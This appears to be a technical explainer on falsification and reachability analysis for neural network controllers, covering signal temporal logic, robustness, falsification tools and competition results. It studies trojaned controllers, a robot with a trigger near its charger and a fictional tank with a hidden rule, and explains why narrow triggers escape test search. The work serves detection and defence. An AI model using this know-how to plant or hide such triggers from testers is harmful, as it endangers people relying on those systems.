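# Falsification and reachability search for hidden unsafe behavior in neural network controllers

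## The control loop, the unsafe set and the hidden trigger

Falsification and reachability analysis both use a mathematical model of a control system to find dangerous behavior. Falsification simulates the model, looking for a run that breaks a safety requirement. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can enter from a given range of starting states. Engineers first used both methods on conventional controllers. Neural networks are harder to check because their behavior depends on thousands of fitted weights, and nobody can tell from the weights what a network will do in an untested state.

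A neural network that controls a physical plant can pass its ordinary tests and still drive the plant into danger from a small set of states. Training sometimes leaves such a flaw by accident, and sometimes a person with access to the network inserts it along with a trigger that activates it. In both cases, the tester has much the same problem of finding a few bad states without knowing where they are.

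### The closed loop

The plant is the physical system under control, such as a tank, a vehicle or a generator. Its state is the list of numbers that determines how it evolves next, given its inputs. For one car following another, the list holds the position, speed and acceleration of each car, so the state dimension is six. The plant's equation of motion has the form

x' = f(x, u)

where x is the state, u is the controller's command and x' is the rate at which the state changes. Plant and controller together, each acting on the other, form the closed loop.

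A digital controller works in steps of a fixed length. At the start of each step, the network reads the state, often together with a reference such as a target speed, and computes a command. The actuators hold that command for the whole step while the plant moves according to f. The cycle then repeats with the new state. Control engineers call this scheme sample-and-hold, or zero-order hold. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) treats both the command and the reference as constant within each step, so the equation of motion determines the plant's path from one reading to the next.

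The controller does not correct the plant within a control step. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares verification tools on benchmark loops, including a cruise control whose network issues a new acceleration command every 0.1 s. At 30 m/s, the car travels 3 m between commands.

The network's outputs at one step influence its inputs at the next. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, treats this as a central difficulty of the subject. Checking the network alone therefore does little to establish whether the control loop is safe. A command to accelerate that is harmless on an open road is dangerous behind a braking truck, and we need the plant's equation to work out whether the loop can get from one situation to the other.

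Both methods therefore need f or a simulator that stands in for it, and some plants are hard to simulate well. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a learned controller to run the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data center. They trained it on operating records because the heat flows in such a room are too complex to simulate accurately at reasonable cost. A tester searching that loop for unsafe behavior would first need a model, and the model's accuracy would limit the accuracy of the results.

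### Where the loop starts and where it must not go

Whether a controller is safe has a definite answer only once the initial set, the unsafe set and the time horizon are fixed. The initial set contains the starting states that the analysis covers. The unsafe set contains the states that the plant must never enter. The time horizon is how long the analysis follows the loop, in seconds or control steps.

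In the cruise-control benchmark, the lead car starts between 79 and 100 m ahead at about 32 m/s, and the following car starts at about 30 m/s. The lead car then brakes suddenly. The unsafe set contains every state in which the gap is smaller than 10 m plus 1.4 s times the following car's speed, which comes to 52 m at 30 m/s. A 40 m gap that is safe in slow traffic is therefore unsafe at motorway speed. The horizon is 5 s, or 50 control steps.

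*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the matching formal definition for a loop that advances in discrete steps. Let X₀ be the initial set and Xₜ the set of all states that the loop can occupy after t steps. The loop avoids danger if Xₜ shares no state with the unsafe set for every t from 0 up to the horizon T, so a plant that enters the unsafe set for even one step violates the requirement. The full definition also requires the loop to reach a goal, because a controller that kept the car parked would pass the avoidance test.

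A verdict holds only for those three choices. In another benchmark from the tool comparison, the controller adjusts the attitude of a rotating body with six state variables. Each variable starts within an interval only 0.01 wide, and the horizon is 3 s. A proof of safety for that benchmark does not cover other starting states or anything that happens after 3 s.

### What makes unsafe behavior hidden

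A controller can be unsafe from some starting states even if no one has tampered with it. The same benchmark set includes VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which neural networks advise the pilot every second to climb, descend or carry on. CORA, one of the tools in the comparison, analyzed encounters that differed only in the aircraft's initial vertical speed. Assuming the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, CORA proved that no near miss occurs for initial speeds of −19.5 and −22.5 feet per second, but found violations at −25.5 and −28.5.

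A tester who tries all four speeds will see that behavior, so it isn't hidden. Unsafe behavior is hidden when it occurs only in a small part of the controller's input space that ordinary runs don't enter. The input space is every combination of numbers that the network can read, including references. The trigger region is the part of the input space where hidden behavior switches on. A trojaned, or backdoored, controller is one that someone has altered to misbehave only in a trigger region.

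Ordinary operation covers very little of a controller's input space. The data-center controller of Zhan and colleagues reads about 80 numbers every two to five minutes. It ran for more than 2,000 hours without a safety violation, which amounts to roughly 24,000 to 60,000 sets of readings. Dividing only 16 of the 80 inputs into "low" and "high" gives 65,536 combinations, more than the number of sets in the whole trial. The readings were also unevenly spread, because a working controller keeps temperatures close to where they should be. Nothing suggests that this controller has a hidden fault, but the trial could not have ruled one out.

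An attacker can exploit the same clustering. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which proposes a defense for learned controllers in mobile radio networks, defines a backdoored policy as one that agrees with the normal policy on every state the normal policy visits in operation. Under that definition, a tester could record any number of trigger-free runs and find no difference. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) requires only approximate agreement on inputs without the trigger, which is closer to what a trained network can achieve. It also distinguishes instant triggers, which can be a single specific state, from sequential triggers, which need a pattern over several steps.

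A plausibility check on the sensor readings could catch a crude trigger. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) concentrates on triggers made of conditions that are within the environment's normal range but extremely rarely occur together. A filter for impossible values would miss these triggers because each reading is normal on its own.

### A trojaned robot at its charging station

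In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (February 2026), Younesi, Lucia and Youssef simulated a trojaned controller for a robot that monitors stock in a shop. The robot has two driven wheels. Every 0.2 s, the controller reads five numbers (two for position, one for heading and two for the target point) and sets the speed of each wheel. The trigger region is a 20 by 20 cm square around the charging station.

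The altered controller misbehaves inside the square in one of two ways. In one version it stops the wheels, and the simulated robot froze about 9 cm short of the charging point. In the other it multiplies both wheel commands by ten, so the robot lunges forward where it should be docking. Outside the square, the robot followed its path almost normally.

Younesi and colleagues measured activity as the average deviation of the wheel-speed multiplier from its normal value, scaled so that 0 means no interference and 1 means the full effect. Activity was 0.925 inside the square and 0.034 outside for the tenfold version, and 0.901 inside and 0.011 outside for the stopping version.

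The two activity figures outside the square correspond to very different deviations in the wheel commands. In the tenfold version, the multiplier ranges from 1 to 10, so an activity of 0.034 means an average deviation of about 0.3, or wheel commands about 30 percent off. In the stopping version, 0.011 means about 1 percent. The multiplier stayed close to 1 for most of the route, so much of the larger deviation probably arose near the edge of the square. Even so, the tenfold trojan has some effect outside the square, and careful logs of the wheel speeds might show it.

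Before anyone altered it, the network imitated a conventional controller fairly well. Its accumulated tracking error along the path was 57.84, about 5.5 percent higher than the conventional controller's 54.82.

This trigger is easy to find because the robot drives to the charging station whenever it needs power. Any test that includes a charging visit will encounter it, and only a test confined to the robot's working route would miss it. The attack depends largely on being mistaken for a malfunction, since a robot that stops just short of its charger looks broken and a sudden lurch looks like a sensor error. Younesi and colleagues also describe narrower triggers, which would require a particular heading and destination at the same time, but the two attacks they simulated used position alone. Their results are good evidence that a trojaned controller can act strongly inside a small region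 and weakly outside it, but they give little reason to think a sensible test plan would miss such a controller.

### A tank with a hidden rule

A fictional water tank, with a rarer trigger than the robot's, is small enough for arithmetic by hand.

- The state is the water level x, in metres. The initial set runs from 0 to 8.5 m.
- The reference is a setpoint r between 2 and 8 m. An operator chooses it, and it stays the same for the whole run.
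- In each control step the level changes by the command u, so the next level is x + u.
- The normal command is u = 0.2(r − x).
- The unsafe set is every level above 9 m.
- A hidden rule replaces the normal command with u = +4.2 whenever x is in [5.0, 5.1] and r is in [3.0, 3.1].

Without the hidden rule, the tank is safe. The next level is x + 0.2(r − x) = 0.8x + 0.2r, a weighted average of the present level x and the setpoint r, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The initial level and every setpoint are at most 8.5 m, so the level stays at or below 8.5 m over any horizon.

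When x = 5.05 and r = 3.05, the normal command would be −0.4 and the tank would drain to 4.65 m. The hidden rule instead adds 4.2 m, which raises the level to 9.25 m. From any point in the trigger region, the next level is between 9.2 and 9.3 m, inside the unsafe set. One step later, the normal command applies again and lowers the level from 9.25 to 8.01 m. The violation lasts for a single reading, so a check of only the final level could easily miss it.

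The controller's input space is a rectangle, 8.5 m of levels by 6 m of setpoints. The trigger region covers 0.01 of its 51 square units, or one part in 5,100. A run can start outside this region and enter it later. From x = 5.5 with r = 3.05, the normal command lowers the level to 5.01 m, inside the region, and the next step takes it to 9.21 m. If the run starts 10 cm lower, at x = 5.4 with the same setpoint, the level drops past the region to 4.93 m and keeps falling toward 3.05 m, so the run never shows any sign of the trigger.

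In a real trojaned network, the rule would be spread over the weights, so a reviewer could not find it as a line of code. Its boundaries would also be blurred, much as those of the robot's rule seem to have been.

### One bad trajectory, or all of them

A trajectory is the sequence of states that the loop passes through in one run. Falsification looks for a single trajectory that breaks the requirement. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools in a falsification competition. These tools typically pick a starting configuration and input signals, simulate the loop, and compute how close the run came to a violation, a number called robustness. They use that number to guide the search and stop at the first violation. For the tank, a successful search might return x = 5.05 and r = 3.05. Anyone with the model can replay that run and see the level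 reach 9.25 m, which is enough to show that the modeled loop is unsafe. A thousand safe runs would not prove the loop safe, because the next run might start ten centimetres higher and break the requirement.

Reachability analysis covers all the trajectories at once. After one step from the full initial set, with every permitted setpoint, the normal tank can be at any level from 0.4 to 8.4 m. The trojaned tank can be at any of those levels or at any level from 9.2 to 9.3 m. That separate band comes from the hidden rule, and the analysis finds it without having to sample the right starting level. If the set had stayed clear of the unsafe levels at every step up to the horizon, no run from the initial set could have reached them in that time, including runs that nobody simulated. For a neural network, the tools can usually compute only an over-approximation, a set that contains all the reachable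 states and usually some unreachable ones, so an overlap with the unsafe set may be a false alarm.

In practice, falsification and reachability analysis are used together. On most of the benchmarks, according to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA repeats that run as a set computation, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors and does not count as proof. If none does, CORA tries to prove that the loop is safe starting from any state in the initial set.

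## Writing safety as a formula and searching for a violation

A falsification tool needs a requirement that a computer can check against a simulated run, and a measure of how close the run came to breaking it. The simplest kind of requirement is to stay out of an unsafe set. Others involve timing, which a list of forbidden positions cannot express. For example, a levitating magnet may be allowed to stray from its reference position as long as it returns within two seconds. Most falsification tools therefore take requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language introduced by Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic in 2004 for describing how signals behave over time.

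### Building a formula

The smallest STL formula is an atom, an inequality that is true or false at each moment, such as "speed at most 120". Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, write every atom as h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where h is a function of the signals at time t. For the speed limit, h is 120 − speed. Larger formulas follow a short grammar, in which φ stands for any formula:

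φ ::= true | atom | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". The formula φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ is true at time t if φ₂ is true at some moment between t + a and t + b, and φ₁ is true from t up to that moment.

"Eventually", written F[a,b] φ, is short for true U[a,b] φ and means that φ holds at some moment in the window. "Always", written G[a,b] φ, is short for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ and means that φ holds throughout the window. "Or" and "if … then" can be defined using "not" and "and".

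A speed limit of 120 for the first 20 s is then written G[0,20](speed ≤ 120), and the requirement for the fictional water tank is G[0,T](x ≤ 9), where T is the time horizon. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an aviation example in which ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100) must hold at all times, where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances between two aircraft in feet. Operators can also be nested. G[0,70] F[0,30](gap ≥ 15) means that, for every moment in the first 70 s, the gap is at least 15 at some point in the following 30 s.

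### Measuring how close a run came

The robustness of a run is a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. Its absolute value is the margin of satisfaction or violation. A value of zero does not determine whether the run satisfies the formula. The rules for computing robustness follow the formula's grammar, so a program can start with the atoms and work outward. In the table, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ at time t.

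| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| true | infinity |
| h(x(t)) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | the largest value, over t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t to t′ |

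The score for "and" and "always" is the smallest value, because one failure violates the formula. "Eventually" uses the largest value, because its condition only has to hold once. For "φ₁ until φ₂", each moment at which φ₂ could hold is scored by the smaller of φ₂'s value at that moment and φ₁'s lowest value until then, and the formula's score is the highest of these.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues work through the speed limit on a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest. In one run the throttle is fully open at first and then closes, and the speed peaks at 119.6 within the first 20 s. The atom's robustness at each moment is 120 − speed, and "always" takes the smallest of these values, which occurs at the peak:

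120 − 119.6 = 0.4

The run satisfies the requirement by a narrow margin, even though the car passes 120 shortly after the window ends. In the other run, the throttle stays fully open and the speed reaches 120.2 at 20 s. The robustness is 120 − 120.2 = −0.2, so this run is a counterexample.

The same rule detects the tank's brief overflow. The run that reaches 9.25 m for a single reading has a robustness of 9 − 9.25 = −0.25, and later safe readings do not raise it because "always" takes the minimum over the whole run.

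Suppose the two aircraft are 800 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically. The atom d_h < 500 has robustness 500 − 800 = −300, and d_v < 100 has robustness 100 − 60 = 40. "And" takes the smaller value, −300, and "not" reverses its sign to give 300, so the aircraft satisfy the requirement by 300 feet at that moment.

### From a signal to a list of numbers

Falsification tools choose the starting state and any external signals, such as pedal positions or the reference that a controller should follow. They do not choose the controller's own commands. An external signal has a value at every instant, which is too many values to search over, so the tools describe each signal by a few control points.

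*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) divides the time horizon into k equal pieces and holds each input constant within a piece. A system with m inputs then needs k × m numbers, plus those for the starting state. Other tools treat the input values as control points and draw a smooth curve through them. In the car example, seven control points describe the throttle, from 0 to 100, and three describe the brake, from 0 to 325, so a candidate test is a list of ten numbers. The near miss has 100 in the first three places and 0 in the other seven, while the counterexample has 100 in the first seven places and 0 in the last three.

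This choice limits what the search can find. If a fault appears only when the input changes ten times, a tester who allows five constant pieces will miss it. More pieces bring the candidates closer to real signals, but for every input, each extra piece adds a dimension to the search.

With the inputs in this form, falsification is a minimization problem. The tool searches the permitted ranges for the list of numbers z that minimizes the robustness of the simulated run, and it stops at the first negative value. Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, call falsification sound but incomplete because any counterexample it finds is real, but it can miss others.

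### Why the function is hard to minimize

Robustness is usually a jagged function of z. The nested minimums and maximums select one moment and one part of the formula, and a small change in the input can abruptly change which ones are selected. The simulated system makes the function more irregular. The function typically has many local minima, so a search that only moves downhill can stop at one where the robustness is still positive.

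Robustness can also be flat, which gives a search no direction to follow. Some requirements for the simulated car concern the selected gear, which takes only whole-number values. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues observed robustness staying at fixed levels, such as 0.5, while the inputs varied. A narrow trigger region can have the same effect.

Mixing units causes another difficulty. One requirement for the car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 s, the speed stays below 35 for the first 4 s. To violate it, a run must keep the engine below 3,000 rpm for the full 30 s and still reach a speed of 35 in the first 4 s. By the rules above, the robustness is the larger of two numbers, the peak engine speed minus 3,000 and 35 minus the peak speed in the first 4 s. If a run peaks at 3,400 rpm and a speed of 33, the two numbers are 400 and 2, so the robustness is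 400. A run with the same engine peak and a speed of 34 also scores 400, although it came closer to reaching 35. The car's speed doesn't affect the robustness until the engine peak is almost down to the limit. Corso and colleagues note that rescaling the signals helps, but only if the tester knows their ranges in advance.

Smoothing is a partial remedy for the jaggedness. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, replace the minimum of a₁, …, aₘ with

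−(1/k) log(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ))

This expression has a slope everywhere, so a gradient-based optimizer can follow it, and it approaches the true minimum as the smoothing parameter k grows. Kötz and colleagues set k to 2, at which margins of 0.4 and 0.5 give about 0.10 instead of 0.4. Because the optimizer works with this inaccurate value, they run every candidate on the original system and compute its robustness with the exact rules.

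### How the tools search

The toolboxes Breach (Alexandre Donzé, 2010) and S-TaLiRo (Yashwanth Annpureddy and colleagues, 2011) established the basic arrangement of control points, simulator, robustness calculation and optimizer. Much of the current software builds on them. ARIsTEO and ATheNA use S-TaLiRo, Ψ-TaLiRo is its Python version, and ForeSee extends Breach. All of these competed in the 2026 falsification category of ARCH-COMP, the annual competition that Khandait and colleagues report on.

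Uniform random sampling is the simplest search. It draws each z independently, without using the robustness of earlier runs, so it serves as the baseline for other search methods.

Simulated annealing starts from one candidate and proposes a nearby one. If the new robustness is lower, the search moves there. If it is higher by Δ, the search still moves with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search proceeds. The search can therefore climb out of a local minimum early on, before it settles. ATheNA uses this method, but it minimizes a weighted average of robustness and a score that an engineer writes by hand. For the levitating magnet, robustness had a weight of only 0.2, and the rest of the weight was on a rule favoring a low reference at 20 s. ATheNA's team wrote such rules by reverse-engineering each model, so its results partly reflect the team's prior knowledge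 of where to look.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a group of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and ranks them by robustness. It then moves the center of the distribution toward the best candidates, stretches the distribution in the directions that led to improvement, and draws the next group.

Bayesian optimization uses more computation to choose each test. It fits a statistical model to all the results so far, which gives a predicted robustness and an uncertainty for every untried z. It then runs the next simulation where the predicted robustness is low or the uncertainty is high. ConBO-LS, one of the algorithms in Ψ-TaLiRo, samples 100 points before it starts choosing tests this way. It searches for violations of all the requirements for a model under test together, and drops each requirement once it finds a violation. Ψ-TaLiRo also includes Part-X,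 which estimates how much of the input space leads to violations.

#### Learning a substitute for the system

The optimizers described so far keep one number from each simulation and discard the rest of the trajectory. Several tools instead use the trajectories to fit a surrogate, a model that imitates the system but takes less compute to run. Each tool simulates the real system, fits the surrogate, finds a violation in the surrogate, and replays it on the real system. If the replay is safe, the tool adds the new data and fits the surrogate again.

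ARIsTEO fits an ARX model, in which the next output is a weighted sum of recent outputs and delayed inputs. With the settings from the competition, it has the form

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + b₁u(t−2) + b₂u(t−3)

where y is the output, u is the external input, and time runs in samples. ARIsTEO was designed for models that take hours to simulate once, and it runs the original only once before fitting the first surrogate.

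FlexiFal uses a decision tree to predict robustness directly from the control points. The tree divides the input space by thresholds, such as whether the throttle in the second piece is above some value, so each leaf is a box of similar inputs with one predicted robustness. FlexiFal picks a leaf with a negative prediction, or the leaf with the prediction closest to zero if none is negative, and simulates inputs from that box.

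*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes FReaK, which combines falsification with reachability analysis. FReaK first builds a Koopman model, a linear model that uses up to 20 functions of the system's signals, chosen so that their values change almost linearly from one step to the next. It then computes the set of states that the model can reach, combines that set with the STL formula in a mixed-integer linear program, and solves for the least robust trajectory. The input that produces this trajectory becomes the next test.

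Kötz and colleagues learn a nonlinear surrogate instead. They train a neural network to predict the system's rate of change, find a compact equation that approximates the network, and use optimal control to steer the equation toward a violation. Peltomäki and Porres train one network to predict the robustness of a test and another to turn random noise into tests for which the first predicts a violation.

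#### Automata, formula trees and learned policies

FalCAuN reduces the system to a finite machine. It permits a few input values at fixed times, groups the outputs into ranges, and learns from simulations which output range follows each sequence of inputs. A model checker, a program that searches all the behaviors of a finite machine, then looks for a violation, and FalCAuN replays any violation on the real system. FalCAuN can reuse the learned machine for several requirements. It overlooks behavior between the chosen times, so the competition's checks rejected some of its counterexamples.

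ForeSee addresses the problem of mixed units by treating the formula as a tree whose branches are its parts. For the engine-speed requirement, one branch concerns rpm and the other concerns speed. ForeSee picks a path down the tree, measures the part at the end numerically, and treats the other parts as true or false, so it never compares 400 rpm with a speed margin of 2. CMA-ES then searches for inputs that violate the chosen part. ForeSee chooses paths using Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the result to decide how often to return to that branch and reserves some effort for branches it has rarely tried.

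CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to build the input piece by piece. A neural network chooses each piece based on the system's current output. After the simulator runs that piece, a monitor scores how much the latest behavior contributed to a violation, and the network trains on that score. CRLFal therefore gets feedback during a run, whereas the other methods get it only at the end.

GLLMPro uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 in the competition, to choose tests. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness of earlier tests. The model replies with up to eight candidate tests. GLLMPro discards duplicates and any that break the input limits, simulates the rest, and adds the results to the next prompt.

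### What the tools found on neural controllers

In the 2026 competition, each team ran its tool ten times on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. ConBO-LS used a smaller budget of 1,500 simulations for all the requirements of a model together. The organizers report the number of successful runs and the average number of simulations in those runs. They also replayed the submitted counterexamples with a separate checker where it supported the model. Of the two input formats, the free one let teams choose how to describe the signals, within limits, while the fixed one required piecewise-constant signals.

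One benchmark is a magnet that floats above a coil. A neural network sets the coil's current so that the magnet follows a reference position between 1 and 3, over a horizon of 40 s. In the free format the reference may jump at most once every 3 s, and in the fixed format it has exactly three constant segments. The magnet has three requirements:

- NN: whenever the position is off by more than 0.005 + 0.03 times the reference, it must come back within that tolerance in at most 2 s and stay there for 1 s. At a reference of 2, the tolerance is 0.065.
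- NNβ: the same, with 0.04 in place of 0.03. The tolerance at a reference of 2 rises to 0.085, so the requirement is easier to meet and a violation is harder to find.
- NNx: with the reference between 1.95 and 2.05, the magnet must rise above 3.2 in the first second, then settle between 1.75 and 2.25 for half a second, and stay between 1.825 and 2.175 from 2 s to 3 s. A run that misses any of these targets is a violation.

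The table gives successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets. It lists only tools that found a violation.

| Requirement | Input format | Random sampling | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN | free | 10 (38.6) | ForeSee 10 (72.9), ATheNA 10 (198.3), ConBO-LS 10 (366.9), ARIsTEO 3 (25.0) |
| NN | fixed | 10 (277.2) | ATheNA 10 (52.9), ConBO-LS 10 (75.9), ForeSee 10 (126.6), ARIsTEO 10 (129.2), GLLMPro 10 (158.2) |
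| NNβ | free | not run | ForeSee 9 (326.1) |
| NNβ | fixed | not run | GLLMPro 10 (170.1), ForeSee 5 (808.8), ARIsTEO 4 (357.8), ATheNA 1 (305.0) |
| NNx | free | not run | none |
| NNx | fixed | 8 (457.1) | ARIsTEO 10 (141.5), ConBO-LS 10 (143.7), ATheNA 10 (227.6) |
| Steam condenser | both | not run | none |

Random sampling did better than every optimizer on NN in the free format. ARIsTEO's lower average of 25.0 simulations covers only the three runs that succeeded. Roughly one random test in 39 violated the requirement in this format, which was common enough that guiding the search brought no benefit. In the fixed format, only about one random test in 277 violated the same requirement, and all five other tools needed fewer simulations than random sampling. The controller and the requirement were the same, so the choice of input format alone made violations about seven times rarer.

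On NNx in the fixed format, random sampling failed in two of ten runs. Including the 3,000 simulations from those two runs, about one simulation in 830 produced a violation. The three tools that succeeded in all ten runs were more efficient, but with so few runs, the difference between eight and ten successes is only weak evidence that they are more reliable. Nobody ran random sampling on NNβ, so the same comparison can't be made there.

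The competition's checker did not confirm the violations that ARIsTEO and ATheNA reported for the magnet. It had also rejected some of their magnet results in 2025, but the organizers inspected those by hand and found them correct, so the fault was probably in the checker.

Kötz and colleagues report much lower test counts for the magnet, though these are not directly comparable with the table. Their method found violations of NN in all ten runs after 3.0 tests on average, of NNβ in all ten after 2.4, and of NNx in six of ten after 4.8, with a limit of ten tests per run. They let the optimizer choose the reference freely within its bounds, on a time grid of 0.2 s for NN and NNβ. Their counterexamples change the reference rapidly, so the magnet never gets the settling time that the requirement assumes. The competition's limit of one jump every 3 s rules out many such inputs. The low counts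 still show that the surrogate is accurate enough to plan with.

#### The steam condenser

The other neural benchmark is a steam condenser in which a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, balances energy and cooling water. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 s to 35 s. The external input varies only between 3.99 and 4.01, and the fixed format divides it into 20 pieces. Since the permitted band is 0.5 wide, the robustness cannot exceed 0.25, yet no tool in the 2026 competition brought it below zero.

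In 2025, FReaK found a violation for the condenser in all ten runs in the free format, after 45.1 simulations on average. No other tool found one in 2025 or 2026, and FReaK did not take part in 2026, so the condenser would look safe from that year's results alone. In the same 2025 format, FReaK also succeeded in every run on NN, NNβ and NNx, with averages of 2.0, 30.9 and 192.3 simulations. It may have succeeded because it solves for the whole input signal at once on its surrogate, while other tools try one candidate after another, but the competition did not test that explanation.

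### A language model as the optimizer

LLM-Falsifier (Arjomandbigdeli et al., September 2026) replaces the optimizer in Ψ-TaLiRo with a language model. The main experiments used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with high reasoning effort. A program extracts each input's name and range from the model files and puts them in a prompt with the STL formula. The language model returns one list of control points, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt, which keeps the ten most recent tests.

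Besides the robustness, each entry gives the output at several times and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness. For the near miss in the car example, the prompt lists a robustness of 0.419, determined by a speed of 119.6 at 20 s. The language model can infer from this that the car needs to go slightly faster just before the window ends.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested 21 requirements from the 2025 competition in the free format, with ten runs each. To limit costs, they capped each run at 100 simulations, compared with 1,500 for the competing tools. LLM-Falsifier beat the best competition result on 12 of the 21 requirements and tied it on two. On six requirements, its first test produced a violation in every run. An ordinary numerical optimizer has no information before its first result, so it could do that only by luck or with a good default.

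Much of the advantage comes from the names. In a separate experiment with gpt-5-nano, a smaller model, one prompt listed the inputs only by number and gave no formula. The model needed 25.2 simulations on average to find inputs that broke the car's speed limit, and it failed in one run of ten. When the prompt included the formula and the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed", the model succeeded in every run, after 1.4 simulations on average. It could use what it had learned about cars, which helps with finding faults that follow from ordinary physics but would help little with finding a trigger that an attacker had placed at an arbitrary combination of readings.

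Names cannot explain the first-try success on NNx, one of the six, because gpt-5-nano found a violation on its first test in all ten runs even when the prompt gave neither names nor formula. With nothing to reason from, it must have succeeded with some simple default input. This is hard to reconcile with the competition, where four tools used up to 1,500 simulations per run on NNx in the free format without finding a violation. The two set-ups may have differed in some detail. The comparison with random sampling does not settle the matter, because Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list random sampling as finding nothing on NNx, NNβ, the steam condenser and an F-16 benchmark, whereas Khandait and colleagues state in the 2025 report that nobody ran it on those four.

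A search that uses fewer simulations is not necessarily faster. On the car benchmark, one cycle with gpt-5-mini took 81.8 s on average, so a full run of 100 cycles would take more than two hours. The method suits systems that are slow to simulate. Larger models with more reasoning effort mostly did better in these tests, and newer models may improve on the results.

LLM-Falsifier did poorly on the other neural-controller requirements. It found a violation of NN in one run of ten, after 97 simulations, and found none for NNβ or the steam condenser's requirement. The cap of 100 simulations may explain the failure on NNβ, since GLLMPro needed 170 on average to find a violation in the fixed format. The cap does not explain the result on NN, because random sampling, at its rate in the competition, would find a violation within 100 simulations in about 93 percent of runs.

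## Why a narrow trigger is hard to find by search

On the floating magnet, about one random test in 39 violated the tracking requirement in the competition's free input format. A hidden trigger can be a hundred times rarer, so random testing needs many more runs to find it and good guidance is more useful. Falsification tools use robustness to guide the search, but a run that misses the trigger region is identical to a run of the untampered loop, so its robustness contains no information about the trigger.

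### Robustness leads away from the trigger

A test of the fictional water tank consists of two numbers, the starting level x₀ and the setpoint r. The test's robustness is 9 minus the highest water level in the run.

Without the hidden rule, a run that starts above the setpoint r is highest at the start, so its robustness is 9 − x₀. A run that starts below r climbs toward it, so its robustness stays above 9 − r, which is at least 1. The lowest possible robustness is therefore 0.5, for a start at 8.5 m.

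The trigger region spans levels of 5.0 to 5.1 m and setpoints of 3.0 to 3.1 m. With r = 3.05 m, the trojaned tank gives these values:

| Starting level (m) | Robustness |
|---|---|
| 4.95 | 4.05 |
| 5.05 | −0.25 |
| 5.15 | 3.85 |
| 8.50 | 0.50 |

The values on either side of the trigger lie on the same straight line, with no sign of the drop of about 4 between them. A search that follows this line toward lower values moves to higher starting levels.

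An optimizer that stays in the top 37 cm of the range of starting levels does worse than random sampling, because it will never find the violation. From any start above about 8.13 m, the level passes over the trigger region within one control step, whatever the setpoint. With r = 3.05 m, for example, a run from 8.5 m goes from 5.28 to 4.84 m in one step. Simulated annealing can leave that part of the range, but a move from 8.5 m to a start beside the trigger raises the robustness by about 3.4. The search accepts such a move with a probability of about 3 percent at temperature 1 and 0.1 percent at temperature 0.5.

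The same argument applies to more sophisticated optimizers. If a tester runs one with the same random seed on the normal tank and the trojaned tank, the results are identical until a test enters the trigger region, so the optimizer generates the same tests in the same order up to that point. Its chance of finding the trigger therefore depends only on where it would search on the normal tank.

Fitting a surrogate does not help, because the trajectories are also the same up to that point. The surrogates that Kötz and colleagues fitted to the magnet predicted a robustness of −2.13 for a counterexample that scored −2.014 on the original system. A surrogate of the tank could be just as accurate and still not contain the trigger. Kötz and colleagues also do not count violations found by luck when their optimizer fails to converge. That is sensible for measuring the method, but someone searching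 for a trigger should keep them all.

In *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards (2018) use robustness only as a heuristic score and add a preference for simple inputs. Their search favors the minimum and maximum of each input, then the midpoints, then the quarter points, and so on. They observed that coarse inputs, or small changes to them, are enough for typical problems.

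That preference doesn't help when the trigger is in the interior of the input space. If the two inputs are the tank's starting level and setpoint, the coarsest combinations that set off the trigger are at level 10, with a setpoint of 3.03 m and a starting level of 6.91 or 7.97 m. The 3,841 combinations in levels 0 to 9 are all harmless.

### The chance of a hit

If one random run sets off the trigger with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

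1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

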